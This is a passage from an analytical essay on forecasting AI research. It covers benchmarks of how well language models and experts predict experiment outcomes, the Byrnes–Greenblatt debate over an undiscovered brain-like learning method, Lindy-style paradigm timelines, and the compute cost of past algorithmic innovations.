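independent judges. The correlation here was 0.54, so the 15 practitioners counted as about 1.8. The same may apply to a whole research field. The many researchers who preferred support vector machines in the late 1990s had largely read the same papers and seen the same results, so their number added less weight than it seemed to.

In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found that experts predicted about 20% of experimental results correctly, and leading language models between 14% and 26%. The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer: they were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and on 5% of those they considered infeasible. Experts' predictions can therefore be useful despite the low average, provided people also ask them how predictable each result is.

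Neuroscientists did better in an earlier test by Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. When choosing between the real summary of a study and a copy with altered results, the 171 experts were right 63.4% of the time and the language models 81.4%. Wen and colleagues consider this task easier than judging two separate ideas. The models might also have relied on the altered text reading slightly less naturally. But they did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the results, so they were also using the study's background and methods.

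### Smaller models on the same task

With training, a small language model can predict which of two research ideas will score higher on a benchmark more accurately than one of the largest models. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language benchmarks and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They counted a prediction as correct only if the model picked the better idea whichever of the two was shown first. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 869 test pairs from 20.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5, without special training for the task, scored 61.1%.

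The small model's advantage disappeared in other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. On Wen and colleagues' test set, the team's best small model scored 67.5%. Wen and colleagues' own system had scored 77% on a slightly smaller version of that set.

Mule and colleagues split ideas from the same years between training and testing, which may have helped the model on the original test because it could learn which kinds of method were winning at the time. A forecaster looking ahead wouldn't have that information. One version of the model, which had learned to explain its choices, sometimes gave "more recent" as a reason for choosing an idea, although the descriptions contained no dates.

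Models with no special training can also choose between finished programs a little better than chance. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tested two such models on 18,438 pairs of solutions to machine-learning problems. They picked the better solution 61.5% and 58.8% of the time, while always choosing the more complex one was right 50.8% of the time.

### Predicting how much a change will help

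A researcher with too few chips to test every idea needs to predict how much each would help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, started with a middling solution to each of eight problems from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Three language models proposed and made 288 changes to these solutions. One change added the distance to each airport as an input to a program that estimates New York taxi fares. Five models then predicted the new scores from the task, the code, the old score and the proposed change.

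The team analysed 269 ideas, leaving out failed runs and unusable predictions. To combine results from different problems, it expressed each change as a multiple of the standard deviation ($\sigma$) of the changes on the same problem.

| Model | $R^2$ | Share of the best idea's gain | Correct on direction | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 70% | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 64% | 78% | 0.57 |
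| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 62% | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 42% | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 36% | 69% | 0.21 |

$R^2$ runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another explains. Its square root is the correlation $r$, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.7. The third column follows from $r$ if predictions and results both follow bell curves. Measure each in standard deviations from its average. An idea with prediction $P$ then has an expected result of $rP$. Among ten ideas, the highest prediction is 1.54 on average, so the idea with that prediction yields $0.7 \times 1.54 = 1.08$. The idea that really is best yields 1.54, but finding it requires running all ten. With $m_n$ as the average highest value among $n$ ideas, the ratio is

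$$\frac{\text{expected result of the top-ranked idea}}{\text{expected result of the best idea}} = \frac{r\,m_n}{m_n} = r = \sqrt{R^2}$$

The number of ideas cancels out. The 70% is relative to the average idea, so if most ideas are harmful, the one predicted to do best could still lower the score.

These figures probably overstate how well the models would choose in practice, because the team had asked for half of the ideas to be plausible changes that would lower the score, so that the results would cover both directions. Ideas meant to help did so 67% of the time on average, and ideas meant to hurt improved the score 19% of the time. Someone who knew only each idea's purpose could therefore have guessed the direction correctly about 74% of the time. The predicting models weren't told the purpose, but they could sometimes have worked it out from the idea.

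Researchers normally choose among ideas that are all meant to help, which are harder to tell apart than a set that includes harmful ones. Suppose that leaving out the harmful ideas cut the variance of the results by 30% but left the unexplained variance the same. For Opus 5.5, $R^2$ would fall from 0.49 to $(0.70 - 0.51)/0.70 = 0.27$, and the top-ranked idea would yield 52% of the best idea's gain. The 30% is an illustration, since Bansal and colleagues don't report $R^2$ separately for the ideas meant to help.

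Accuracy also varied a lot between problems. Opus 5.5's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Each idea was tested only once, so some of the error may be random variation that nobody could have predicted.

All five models underestimated large changes. The slope of Opus 5.5's predictions against the actual changes was 0.61, so when a change improved the score by $2\sigma$, it predicted about $1.2\sigma$ on average. An uncertain forecaster should keep predictions closer to the average, though Bansal and colleagues treat this as a systematic error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an $R^2$ of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5's predicted changes were therefore slightly too large, and the actual change was on average about $0.49/0.61$, or 80%, of the change it predicted.

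The same reasoning applies to historical breakthroughs. Even good forecasters will usually have underestimated the greatest successes, so experts' underestimating a breakthrough is weak evidence that they judged badly.

### Questions about architecture

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested predictions about architecture separately in *ArchitectureIQ*. Participants read descriptions of an artificial dataset and three training recipes, then predicted which recipe would work best. The team kept only questions with a clear winner across ten runs from different random starts. Leading models answered about 76% of 500 questions correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Ten machine-learning researchers each attempted 50 of the questions and averaged 51%, with a best score of 66%.

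When the recipes differed only in the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's weights), the leading models were right 85% to 87% of the time. When they differed only in architecture, most leading models were right 58% to 61% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra only 38%. The best of ten people scored 65% on the architecture questions, but that score is probably based on about 17 questions.

The models' predictions also depended too little on the dataset. Some pairs of questions compared the same recipes on different datasets, and the better recipe changed with the dataset. Accuracy on these was between 46% and 50%, about what a model would get by choosing the same recipe both times. The best architecture can depend on the task, so this weakness would matter to anyone trying to predict which method will reach a new goal.

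### Running experiments instead of predicting them

A laboratory doesn't need to predict results well if its experiments are cheap enough. Suppose it has 100 ideas whose results follow a bell curve. If its predictions correlate with results as well as those of Opus 5.5 ($r = 0.7$), it can run only the top-ranked idea and expect a result $1.76\sigma$ above average. A laboratory that can't predict results can expect about the same by running 16 ideas at random and keeping the best. Good predictions therefore save 15 runs, which is $300 if a run costs $20 and $1.5 billion if a run costs $100 million.

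Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured this trade-off at Meta with an AI agent that writes and tests machine-learning programs. The agent had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 tasks. At each step it proposed 15 changes, and the team compared several ways of choosing which one to run. In the scores below, 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent chose | Average score |
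|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By a language model's prediction | 0.711 |
| By prediction after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all 15 at no cost in time and keeping the best | 0.748 |

The last row is an ideal that no real agent could reach. Prediction alone achieved 42% of the possible improvement, and adding pilots raised this to 70%, even though the pilots used some of the 24 hours. Both methods matched the random agent's final score after about 15 hours. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that records of earlier experiments can also improve predictions.

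In another test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 experts each chose a whole series of experiments, which the same AI programmer carried out for everyone. Each of the eight research tasks had a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia chip. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempt with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

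By this measure, models improved about 85-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5. Their ability to predict results has improved more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. The models' error has fallen about halfway from the error of a baseline that repeats the last score to the lowest error that random variation allows. The two measures use different scales, but they suggest that models can get much better at finding good methods by trial without getting equally good at predicting the results.

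Trial and error also requires a reliable way to tell whether a result is better. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0 went from a compute advantage over the experts (1.12) to a disadvantage (0.54). Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

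Agents don't yet seem especially good at choosing among their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers, forecast whether each would meet a target, and rank them. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such experiments succeeded. But a fresh copy of the same model, which hadn't designed the experiments, forecast about as well. An agent's first choice was the most valuable of its five experiments 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment it had written down first worked about as well. Other language models judged which experiments were valuable, so this result depends partly on their judgments.

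Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI agents already do much of their own research work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI reported in September that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but that people still set the research priorities. Kanke cites an early 2026 assessment of four leading laboratories by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which found no sign that any of them let agents choose research directions or divide the budget.

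Independent evidence also suggests that agents are better at doing research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

### New paradigms and very large runs

These prediction tests mostly compare variations on existing methods. They can't show whether anyone would foresee a new paradigm, meaning a family of methods with a different basic approach. Each question needs a known result, so somebody must already have thought of both methods and made them work well enough to compare. A forecaster could therefore be excellent at ranking the listed methods without noticing that the best one is missing. A similar test in 2011 could have asked which hand-designed features would help a support vector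 machine most on ImageNet, but it couldn't have included AlexNet, which came a year later.

Automated experiments could in principle find the missing method, but so far they have mostly explored nearby ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by searching the literature for each component. None contained a newly invented component, nor did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the lack of inventions may be due as much to the short tasks as to the models' limits. In Kanke's study, where the agents could choose their own questions, reviewers judged that 5% of the experiments opened a new direction.

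The compute needed for a trial is a separate obstacle. The chip used in *TasteVal* has a peak rate of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so it could do about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in 40 hours. Training GPT-3 took about 2,000 times as much, and training the largest models since has taken far more. An agent can propose hundreds of new designs for models of that size in an afternoon, but no company can afford to train them all.

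Laboratories test methods at small scale first and spend the large budget on whichever does best. When small results predict large ones, researchers have much less need to predict which methods will work. This approach works badly for a method that needs scale to succeed, as DeepSeek found when its reinforcement learning failed on smaller models. Someone then has to decide whether to pay for a large trial without a successful small one.

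## The case for an undiscovered brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects AGI to come from a way of learning that the human brain uses but nobody has yet worked out (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). If he is right, forecasters can't rank the method that will matter most, because nobody has described it yet. It would also mean that most of the field has converged on methods that will fall short, and that a small group could overtake it with almost no warning.

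His standard for AGI is higher than most. The system must be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, all without any human help. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

### From the cortex to superintelligence

Byrnes starts from the belief that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever companies add to them. He says he won't argue for this there, but he gives one reason later in the essay. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which produces impressive abilities quickly but which he thinks is naturally limited to what people already know. He contrasts this with deaf children in Nicaragua, who invented a grammatical language without having one around them. He doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical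 text would do the same.

Byrnes then points to the brain as proof that another method exists. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns everything from vision to physics. People with the same basic brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, though evolution could not have prepared them for any of these. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but these contradict one another, and nobody has turned one into a program that does much. A correct and complete theory would yield a program that could do whatever the cortex does.

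The next step in the argument is that this algorithm has a "simple(ish) core", since the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. The genome's limited size supports this less than it seems to. Its three billion letters, each one of four, can hold 750 megabytes. That is far too little to list every human skill, so the brain must learn most of them, but it is enormous compared with the program that trains a language model. A design could therefore fit in the genome and still be very hard to find.

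Byrnes also expects the method to need very little compute. He guesses that it could reach human level from a random start with a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, which comes to about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Ten of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do that in about 23 days at full speed. He thinks even a single gaming card might be enough, given many months. He bases this on his views, defended elsewhere, about which computations the brain performs.

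His last and most unusual claim is that once the new method does anything that looks impressive and relevant to AGI, only "maybe 0–30 person-years" of research will separate it from superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. By his account, the same gap takes millions of person-years of work in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress with language models.

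The 0 to 30 person-years don't include the work of finding the method, which Byrnes expects to be hard and puts "probably" 5 to 25 years away. He expects the final stretch to be short because a method without imitation has to reach human understanding on its own. When AlphaZero learned Go from scratch, reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going well beyond it took little more. He also thinks the new method won't get much attention until it does something language models can't, and that by then nearly all of it will have been worked out.

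The atomic pile, which was useless just below $k = 1$, shows that one small improvement can separate a useless design from a working one. But Fermi's team could measure how close the pile was to that threshold. Nobody has a similar measurement for intelligence, so researchers cannot check whether a weak brain-like program is close to such a threshold, or whether one exists.

### Why nobody has found it

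AI is now one of the most heavily funded fields in the world, so Christiano's view of crowded fields implies that somebody would probably have found a far better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the possible profit is extreme, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that remains unproved despite a $1 million prize. The proof might be long and intricate, or short but hard to find.

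The example of suitcase wheels does little to support the case for an undiscovered brain-like method, because hardly anyone was looking for them. The Riemann hypothesis is a better example, since many able people have tried to solve it, but it shows only that a hard problem can stay unsolved. It gives no reason to expect a solution within 25 years.

Byrnes's low estimate for compute makes the objection stronger. Slow computers could explain why neural networks struggled in the 1990s, but they can't explain why nobody has found a brain-like method that needs only $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. OpenAI used 15 times as much for GPT-3 in 2020, and many laboratories could have paid for the smaller run since then. So if the method exists, researchers have been missing the idea. Byrnes accepts this and notes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. That record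 is consistent with the idea being very hard to find or with there being no simple idea.

Some critics think that researchers have already found most of the brain-like method. A commenter on Byrnes's essay quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several rivals to the transformer match it without clearly beating it, which suggests to him that scale matters more than design. Another replied that those designs might share a weakness because they share an overall approach. The evidence fits both readings. All of these networks learn by backpropagation from much the same text, so their similar scores are weak evidence about a method that would learn in another way.

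### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply in a comment on the essay. He accepts that something quite different might replace language models, but argues that people will have a weaker version of any new method before they have a complete one. They will combine the weaker version with language models or other techniques, so the result will partly continue existing trends. He also doubts that a method with a simple core would be quick to develop. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, he says, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research.

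Byrnes answers that developers already know about most of the parts that could be added to a language model, such as feedback loops and learning from rewards. He considers the cortex's learning algorithm the most important part, and he doesn't expect it to be useful as an add-on.

They also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks that developers could get useful results from an early brain-like system sooner by giving it a huge amount of human text to imitate, perhaps $10^{26}$ FLOP worth. Byrnes thinks this would get in the way. In his example, when Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she asks him what he means, and a module that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would hinder her learning. Greenblatt replies that developers need only find some use for the data, which needn't involve the brain's own algorithm. His argument seems stronger to me, because AlphaGo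 began by imitating human games and was already a strong player before a version that used no human games replaced it.

Evolution gives another reason to expect useful early versions. It works by small changes, each of which has to be at least harmless, so a commenter argued that the brain must combine many individually useful innovations. If there were 20, researchers might build an impressive system with some of them and then need years to add the others. Byrnes says his claim still holds, because a system with pieces missing might do nothing that language models can't already do, and so wouldn't yet count as impressive. Another participant compared the problem to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines through a series of cruder machines that worked, but somebody who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in.

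In his reply, Byrnes defends his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years partly by moving the point at which the count starts. The more a method must do to qualify as "impressive", the less work remains afterward by definition, and that bar rises whenever language models improve. His forecast would be easier to test if he named a task that the new method must do before the count begins.

### Would early versions need large computers?

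Greenblatt's other main point is that the first working version of a method rarely makes the most efficient use of compute. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far larger cluster of chips to train a system that automates much of AI research. His example is an early version that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. One estimate in the same discussion puts a lifetime at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, close to GPT-3's training run. A thousand times that is $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which only a few companies could afford.

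He also questions the lesson from AlphaZero. He estimates that each tenfold increase in compute moved the program up by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human Go ability. Going from a skilled player, at 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, at 7.5, is a climb of 5.5. The compute must therefore grow by a factor between

$$10^{5.5/4} \approx 24 \quad \text{and} \quad 10^{5.5/2} \approx 560$$

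Greenblatt puts the factor at 30 to 300. For AI systems close to matching the best humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held for the whole climb of 5.5 standard deviations, the factor would be $10^{5.5/1.2}$, or about 38,000. A developer who began with a few chips could quickly rent 100 times as many. A factor of 38,000 would take the project from ten chips to 380,000, which other people would notice.

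Byrnes replies that anyone who expects slow progress has to name an obstacle that would let the method do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. Greenblatt names the efficiency of the algorithm itself, which he expects to improve gradually. Byrnes thinks that once people understand the brain in outline, they will quickly find the refinements in some 100,000 existing papers on its details.

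Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes that apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have cut the compute needed to train language models by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He attributes most of the other gains to better data, longer inputs, and software fitted to particular chips. He takes this as mild support for his side, because it suggests that people get close to a method's limit soon after adopting it.

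Byrnes calls his conclusion a big "if", says that he has never trained a language model, and doesn't regard the analogy as strong evidence. The same history can also be read differently, because the enormous improvement in language models between 2018 and 2026 took a great deal of work on data, chips and training. That work took time even if little of it was algorithmic. Byrnes answers that a brain-like method wouldn't depend on large datasets or large computers, so most of that work would be unnecessary. But this answer assumes part of what he set out to show.

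Earlier breakthroughs in AI only partly support his view. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning model within about four months, which is the sort of speed he has in mind. But after AlexNet's impressive result in 2012, many well-funded teams needed three more years to reach human accuracy on the same photographs, a much narrower goal than superintelligence.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay published that May, that AGI need not be far away even if it requires a new paradigm. Many people who think it requires one conclude that it must be. The transformer was nine years old at the time, and Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. He gets a typical wait of nine years for an advance of the same size, and a 25% chance that it arrives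 within three.

He doesn't write out the mathematics, but a simple assumption gives his numbers. Let $T$ be the time since the last breakthrough and $W$ the unknown wait until the next. The whole gap between the two lasts $T + W$, and the share of it that has already passed is $T/(T+W)$. If we are at a random point in the gap, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than $t$ exactly when the share is smaller than $T/(T+t)$, so

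$$P(W > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

Setting this to 1/2 gives the median, $t = T$. For the 25th percentile, the chance of a longer wait is 3/4, so $3(T+t) = 4T$ and $t = T/3$, which is three years when $T = 9$. The table applies the formula to several dates in Alexander's list of landmark discoveries.

| Last advance of the required size | Years since (to 2026) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
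|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The answer depends heavily on which row applies. Alexander uses the second and third rows because he expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. Someone who thinks the field went wrong before deep learning would use the last row, and the formula would then suggest a long wait.

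The assumption that we are at a random point in the gap is also doubtful, because people mostly ask about the next paradigm during a boom, and booms tend to follow breakthroughs. In 2018, one year after the transformer, the formula would have given a 25% chance of another advance as large within four months, and only an 11% chance that eight more years would pass without one, which is what happened by Alexander's own count. In 1970 the formula would have put the typical wait for the next item on his list at three years, and it took 40. In 2000 it would have put the wait at 33 years, and it took ten. Someone who applied the formula in every year of a long gap would make errors in both directions that balance out, but someone who applied it only in the early years would nearly always expect the next breakthrough too soon.

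However, assuming that large advances arrive at random at a constant average rate gives a similar figure. Alexander's list has four between 1958 and 2017, counting the perceptron as the first, or about one every 17 years up to 2026. The chance of waiting longer than $t$ years is then $e^{-t/17}$, which puts the 25th percentile at 4.9 years and the median at 11.8. So the claim that a major advance could well arrive within five years doesn't depend on Lindy's law, though it does depend on a very short list that was drawn up afterwards and leaves out the failures.

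Alexander thinks the true wait is probably shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown fast and AI systems are beginning to help them. If the formula counts research effort instead of years, and effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017, the 25th percentile falls from three years to 1.3. But most of the new researchers work on language models. If only the effort spent on alternatives matters, the correction could be small or even make the wait longer.

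The bigger gap in Alexander's argument is that he estimates the wait for any advance as large as the transformer, while sceptics think AGI needs a particular one. If one in three advances of that size would supply what is missing, the chance of getting it within three years is about 8%, not 25%. Nobody knows the right fraction. An 8% chance is still high enough to support his conclusion that needing a new paradigm isn't a reason to relax, but too low to support his claim that sceptics should expect AGI about as soon as everyone else.

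The formula also spreads its probability more widely than most people do. With $T = 9$, it gives a 36% chance of a wait under five years and a 26% chance of a wait over 25 years, leaving 38% for the 5-to-25-year range that Byrnes calls probable. One participant in the discussion of his essay put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20% if the current wave of progress fizzles out. The formula gives a 53% chance of a new paradigm in that time, which is compatible with the 20% estimate if many new paradigms would fall short of AGI.

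Alexander's second argument doesn't use the formula. He argues that companies will stay with language models as long as more compute keeps improving them. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try ideas they already have, after which progress resumes from where it stopped. The switch to reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024 went roughly like this, but it worked because usable ideas were available, and Byrnes's case is that the idea he has in mind is not. Alexander also expects the new paradigm to start from the level language models have reached and continue at the same pace, while Byrnes expects it to look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes everything.

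### Where each view departs from present methods

"A new paradigm" can mean a new architecture for the same kind of training or a return to ideas older than deep learning. Alexander suggests thinking of AI methods as a family tree and asking how recent a common ancestor AGI will have with today's chatbots. The table orders some prominent views this way, starting with the smallest departure from today's methods. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, represents those who expect present methods to be enough.

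| Who | What AGI could keep | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Nearly everything | More compute and data, with steady refinements |
| Altman | Most of today's approach | Perhaps a new architecture, as a large gain in efficiency |
| Sutskever | Neural networks and much of their training | A way to learn reliably from far fewer examples |
| LeCun | Deep learning | Models that predict how the world behaves, not which word comes next |
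| Sutton | Neural networks and reinforcement learning | Learning from the system's own experience instead of human text |
| Marcus | Parts of deep learning | Symbolic methods combined with it |
| Byrnes | Broad ideas such as learning from rewards | The learning algorithm of the cortex |

The order of the lower rows is debatable, because Sutton and Byrnes both want systems that learn mainly from rewards and planning. Unlike Sutton, Byrnes expects to find the missing algorithm in the brain and hopes nobody finds it soon.

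Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the trend continues, which he said isn't certain.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. About fourteen months later, he said in a talk that he bet there was "another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain as transformers had been over recurrent networks. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), treats this as a retreat, but Altman could expect a much better architecture and still believe that the current one would lead to AGI at greater cost. His remark does show that the head of a leading company thinks the search for architectures is unfinished.

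In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that companies must scale current systems as far as possible, because scaling would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. He also thought that one or two further breakthroughs might be necessary. This puts his view between the first two rows of the table, though Marcus also describes him as "no longer on board" with scaling.

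Sutskever's view has changed more. In March 2023 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he disputed the claim that next-word prediction could never surpass human performance. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people do, and that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He clarified a few days later that scaling present methods would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

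Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that language models use a great deal of computation but are also a way of putting human knowledge into a system. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the approach he warned against in *The Bitter Lesson*. His position surprised people who had taken language models as the best illustration of the essay's argument.

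LeCun has changed his position least. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds models of the physical world. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He still makes this general claim, although the specific prediction that made it testable, his 2022 example of the object on the table, failed within about a year.

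Byrnes has changed how he states his claim. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he told Liron Shapira that he used to say language models would plateau, but that this was never the right word, since chess engines also keep getting better at chess. He means that in some respects language models will never match a human brain. He admitted that their recent abilities would probably have surprised him if he'd had to guess beforehand. He still thinks they struggle more the further a task is from their training data.

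The new wording is more accurate and harder to refute. A plateau would show up on a chart, but almost any result could be consistent with a permanent weakness in some unspecified respect. The clearest test Byrnes has offered is still growing a company to $1 billion a year with no human help, and a language model that did this would prove him wrong.

*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a disagreement between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers who know the same evidence well. Erdil thought that AGI needed more than larger versions of current architectures, and he saw current models' failures on simple planning puzzles as signs of deep gaps. Barnett acknowledged the failures but expected them to be solved sooner than Erdil did, mainly through more compute and data, especially in reinforcement learning.

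### What the surveys asked

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. According to the report, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

Forecasts on Metaculus appear to show the opposite. In November 2024, the median answer from 267 forecasters to Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* was 95%. The mean was lower, at 85.1%, so a minority must have given much lower probabilities. For example, the mean would have been about the same if 85% of the forecasters had answered 95% and the rest had answered 30%.

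These answers don't conflict, because a method can go beyond scaling current approaches and still be based on deep learning. Sutskever and LeCun could both say that scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI and that the first AGI will be based on deep learning. Someone who expected AGI to need a language model with a better form of memory could also give both answers. The AAAI wording doesn't specify what counts as a current approach. Reinforcement learning for reasoning had been public for only a few months when the report appeared, and some respondents may have taken scaling to mean only training larger models on more text.

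Neither question clearly covers Byrnes's method. A program that copied the cortex might have many layers of artificial neurons and still not learn by backpropagation, and people could argue over whether to call that deep learning. The surveys also sampled different groups, one academics and the other hobbyist and professional forecasters, and both predate most of the progress in reasoning models. They are decent evidence that in early 2025 most academics in the field expected more than scaling to be necessary, and that few forecasters expected the answer to come from outside neural networks. Neither survey included a question about how long the missing part would take to find.

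## How much compute it takes to find a better training method

Byrnes expects the missing method to need so little compute that a small group could find and use it. Researchers usually publish the experiments behind an improvement to language models, so past improvements give some evidence on whether small groups can find important methods or only organisations with large computers can. Three recent studies of these improvements seem to disagree. The first found that modest computers would have been enough to find about half of the improvements in two leading models. The other two traced most of the gains to methods that help mainly in large training runs.

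### What past innovations cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett who posted the Metaculus question.) He chose these models because they were among the best open ones and their developers described the training in detail. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train the models reported in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

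The experiments for the transformer took a total of $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia chips, which together managed about 85 trillion FLOP per second. A single H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, does roughly 1,000 trillion FLOP per second, so at full speed it could repeat all the experiments in about 11 hours.

Some innovations need powerful hardware but very little total compute. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of FLOP, mostly because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. One of the nine, a way of splitting a training run across a cluster, still used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

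Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a legal cap on compute. He considered a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and a cap of eight H100 chips. About half of the innovations were possible under each cap, and he concluded that caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods.

However, the share changes a lot over time. These counts come from the estimates in his appendix, with the cap at $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP:

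| Year of publication | Innovations | Within GPT-2's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2019 | 10 | 8 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 18 | 13 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Barnett estimates that the compute used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine innovations with negligible FLOP. If that continues, the median will reach about $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2028. These figures measure the compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed, so the trend may be less bad for small groups than it looks. Most of the 2024 innovations came from DeepSeek and Meta, which had large clusters and strong reasons to use them. With fewer chips, they would probably have run smaller trials and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

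The estimates may also be too low, because papers rarely report failed experiments. If every success had followed nine failures of the same size, the true compute would be ten times higher, and 15 of the 36 innovations would still have needed less compute than training GPT-2. A more serious omission is the large run that confirms a method. Barnett's figure for the Chinchilla scaling laws is $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, so it evidently excludes the training run that confirmed those laws.

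The evidence for the hardware cap is weaker. Barnett could establish the hardware for only 23 innovations, and 14 of those fit under the cap of eight H100s, one of them barely. Of the 13 innovations whose hardware is unknown, 12 used more compute than GPT-2, so many of them probably ran on larger machines.

### Was it the important half?

A count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. To weigh methods by importance, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance:

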